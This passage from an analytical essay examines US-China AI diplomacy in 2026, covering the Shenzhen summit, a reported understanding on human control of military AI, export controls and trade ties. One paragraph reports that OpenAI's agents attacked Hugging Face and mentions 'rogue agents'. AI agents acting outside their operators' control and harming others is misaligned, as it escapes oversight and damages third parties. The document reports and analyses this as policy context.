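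The Trump-Xi summit did not bring the two leaders closer on regulating AI. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). When asked about regulating advanced AI, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is", while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control.

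### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices at their next meeting for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be the first item on the list to involve frontier development, though the two countries would only compare methods.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Thorbecke, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but Trump gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Either version would be a change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails. But he may have had very little in mind, because in Shenzhen he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to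 Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first describes the understanding as being that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then says that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

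The first rule could forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would allow this as long as a person had ordered the operation. The second would hardly restrict either country, since no government is likely to let software decide to start a war.

China has not confirmed either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. Voice of America found no mention of the military understanding in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing describes it, the understanding is weaker than the Lima pledge, which both governments put in writing.

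It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks in Shenzhen, so the session may have become part of the summit. It is equally unclear whether the two sides exchanged any testing methods.

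### What the five positions would have predicted

China has accepted no limit on AI development while behind, which supporters of waiting for parity can cite. But this is weak evidence that Beijing would refuse a limit, because there is no public sign that Washington has proposed one, and Trump did not want new limits on American companies. The two governments started talking about control a month after *Before parity* appeared, which casts doubt on the essay's stronger claim that a credible conversation has to wait for comparable capabilities. The talks have not yet produced much.

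Neither government has said publicly which AI projects it would treat as threats, though one would expect them to if they were moving towards mutual sabotage. Bessent described the incident channel as a way to deal with accidents and non-state actors, not as a way for one government to warn the other about its laboratories. Private warnings would not appear in these announcements, so deterrence cannot be ruled out, but the public agreements do not prepare for it.

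Among those who want the United States to use its lead, Beall comes closest to describing what has happened. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on a few dangers and compete on everything else. Bessent took a similar position after Shenzhen, saying that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to stay ahead. The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced chips shortly before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance, but Xi still called for more coordination on AI risks. Export controls have therefore not prevented narrow agreements.

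It is harder to show that export controls produced these agreements. A week before the summit, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports. China plainly resented the restrictions, but it did not offer to limit its own AI to get them lifted. Reuters reports that Bessent told CNBC China had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip it was allowed to buy. Offering to let China buy more H200s would therefore probably have given Washington little leverage.

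If shared exposure to uncontrollable AI leads the two countries to cooperate, they should cooperate more as the danger becomes easier to see. Some of the timing fits. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by September Bessent was discussing rogue agents with He Lifeng. But the two leaders had agreed to the dialogue in May, before the attack. Bessent also blamed the attack on OpenAI's management and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. An official who sees loss of control as one company's negligence has reason to discipline the company but little reason to bargain with China. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that the danger is also getting more attention in Beijing, though it appeared too late to explain the September agreements.

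Neither country has tried compensating the other for restraint in AI. The September summit included many trade concessions in both directions, but neither government presented any of them as payment for such restraint. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) lists better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods each way and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tons of American coal.

### Other explanations

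Trade may explain the AI dialogue better than any of these positions does. The Ministry of Commerce's summary of the September talks lists the dialogue seventh of ten items, after coal, farm goods and financial services. Both governments wanted a successful summit, and an agreement to keep talking about AI was easy to add.

This arrangement gives AI the attention of powerful officials, but it also ties the dialogue to the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. Although the leaders reportedly agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, a new tariff dispute would put Bessent and He on opposite sides of a much larger argument. If they continued the AI talks during such a dispute, it would be good evidence that both countries value the talks for their own sake.

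Domestic politics probably helped too. By September prominent Americans in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for tougher rules on AI, and midterm elections were less than six weeks away. A dialogue with China let Trump respond without regulating American companies. For Xi, a call for human control supported China's claim to be a responsible AI power and did not commit Chinese laboratories to anything specific.

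The best explanation for what the agreements contain is that the pledges require little of either country. Both can keep every promise in the table without cancelling a training run or giving up a chip. Parity matters little to such agreements because they don't require China to accept second place or the United States to let it catch up. The incidents and the politics of 2026 help explain why the two governments acted when they did, but not why they left AI development out of the agreements.

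### What analysts thought possible next

Analysts have mostly been hopeful about further talks but cautious about what they could achieve. The two governments have made an early start, as the Carnegie Endowment wanted, but neither mentioned pacing in its September announcement, although the Center for American Progress had urged them to discuss it. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" and praised the May summit for bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

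Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This goes beyond the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected. That exchange looks achievable because laboratories can compare how they test for dangerous abilities without handing over a model. Agreeing on requirements would be much harder, because Trump opposes new rules at home and Chinese experts already worry that joint safety tests could become a cover for spying.

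Improving the existing arrangements would be easier. Yang complains that the incident channel has no standing technical body, and the two governments could create one without settling anything about the size of the American lead. The Arms Control Association criticizes the nuclear pledge because nobody has agreed on definitions, and that criticism applies even more to the Shenzhen understanding. In September Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time in 2026, at an international summit in the United States. It would help if both governments used that meeting to publish a single definition of a "major military action".
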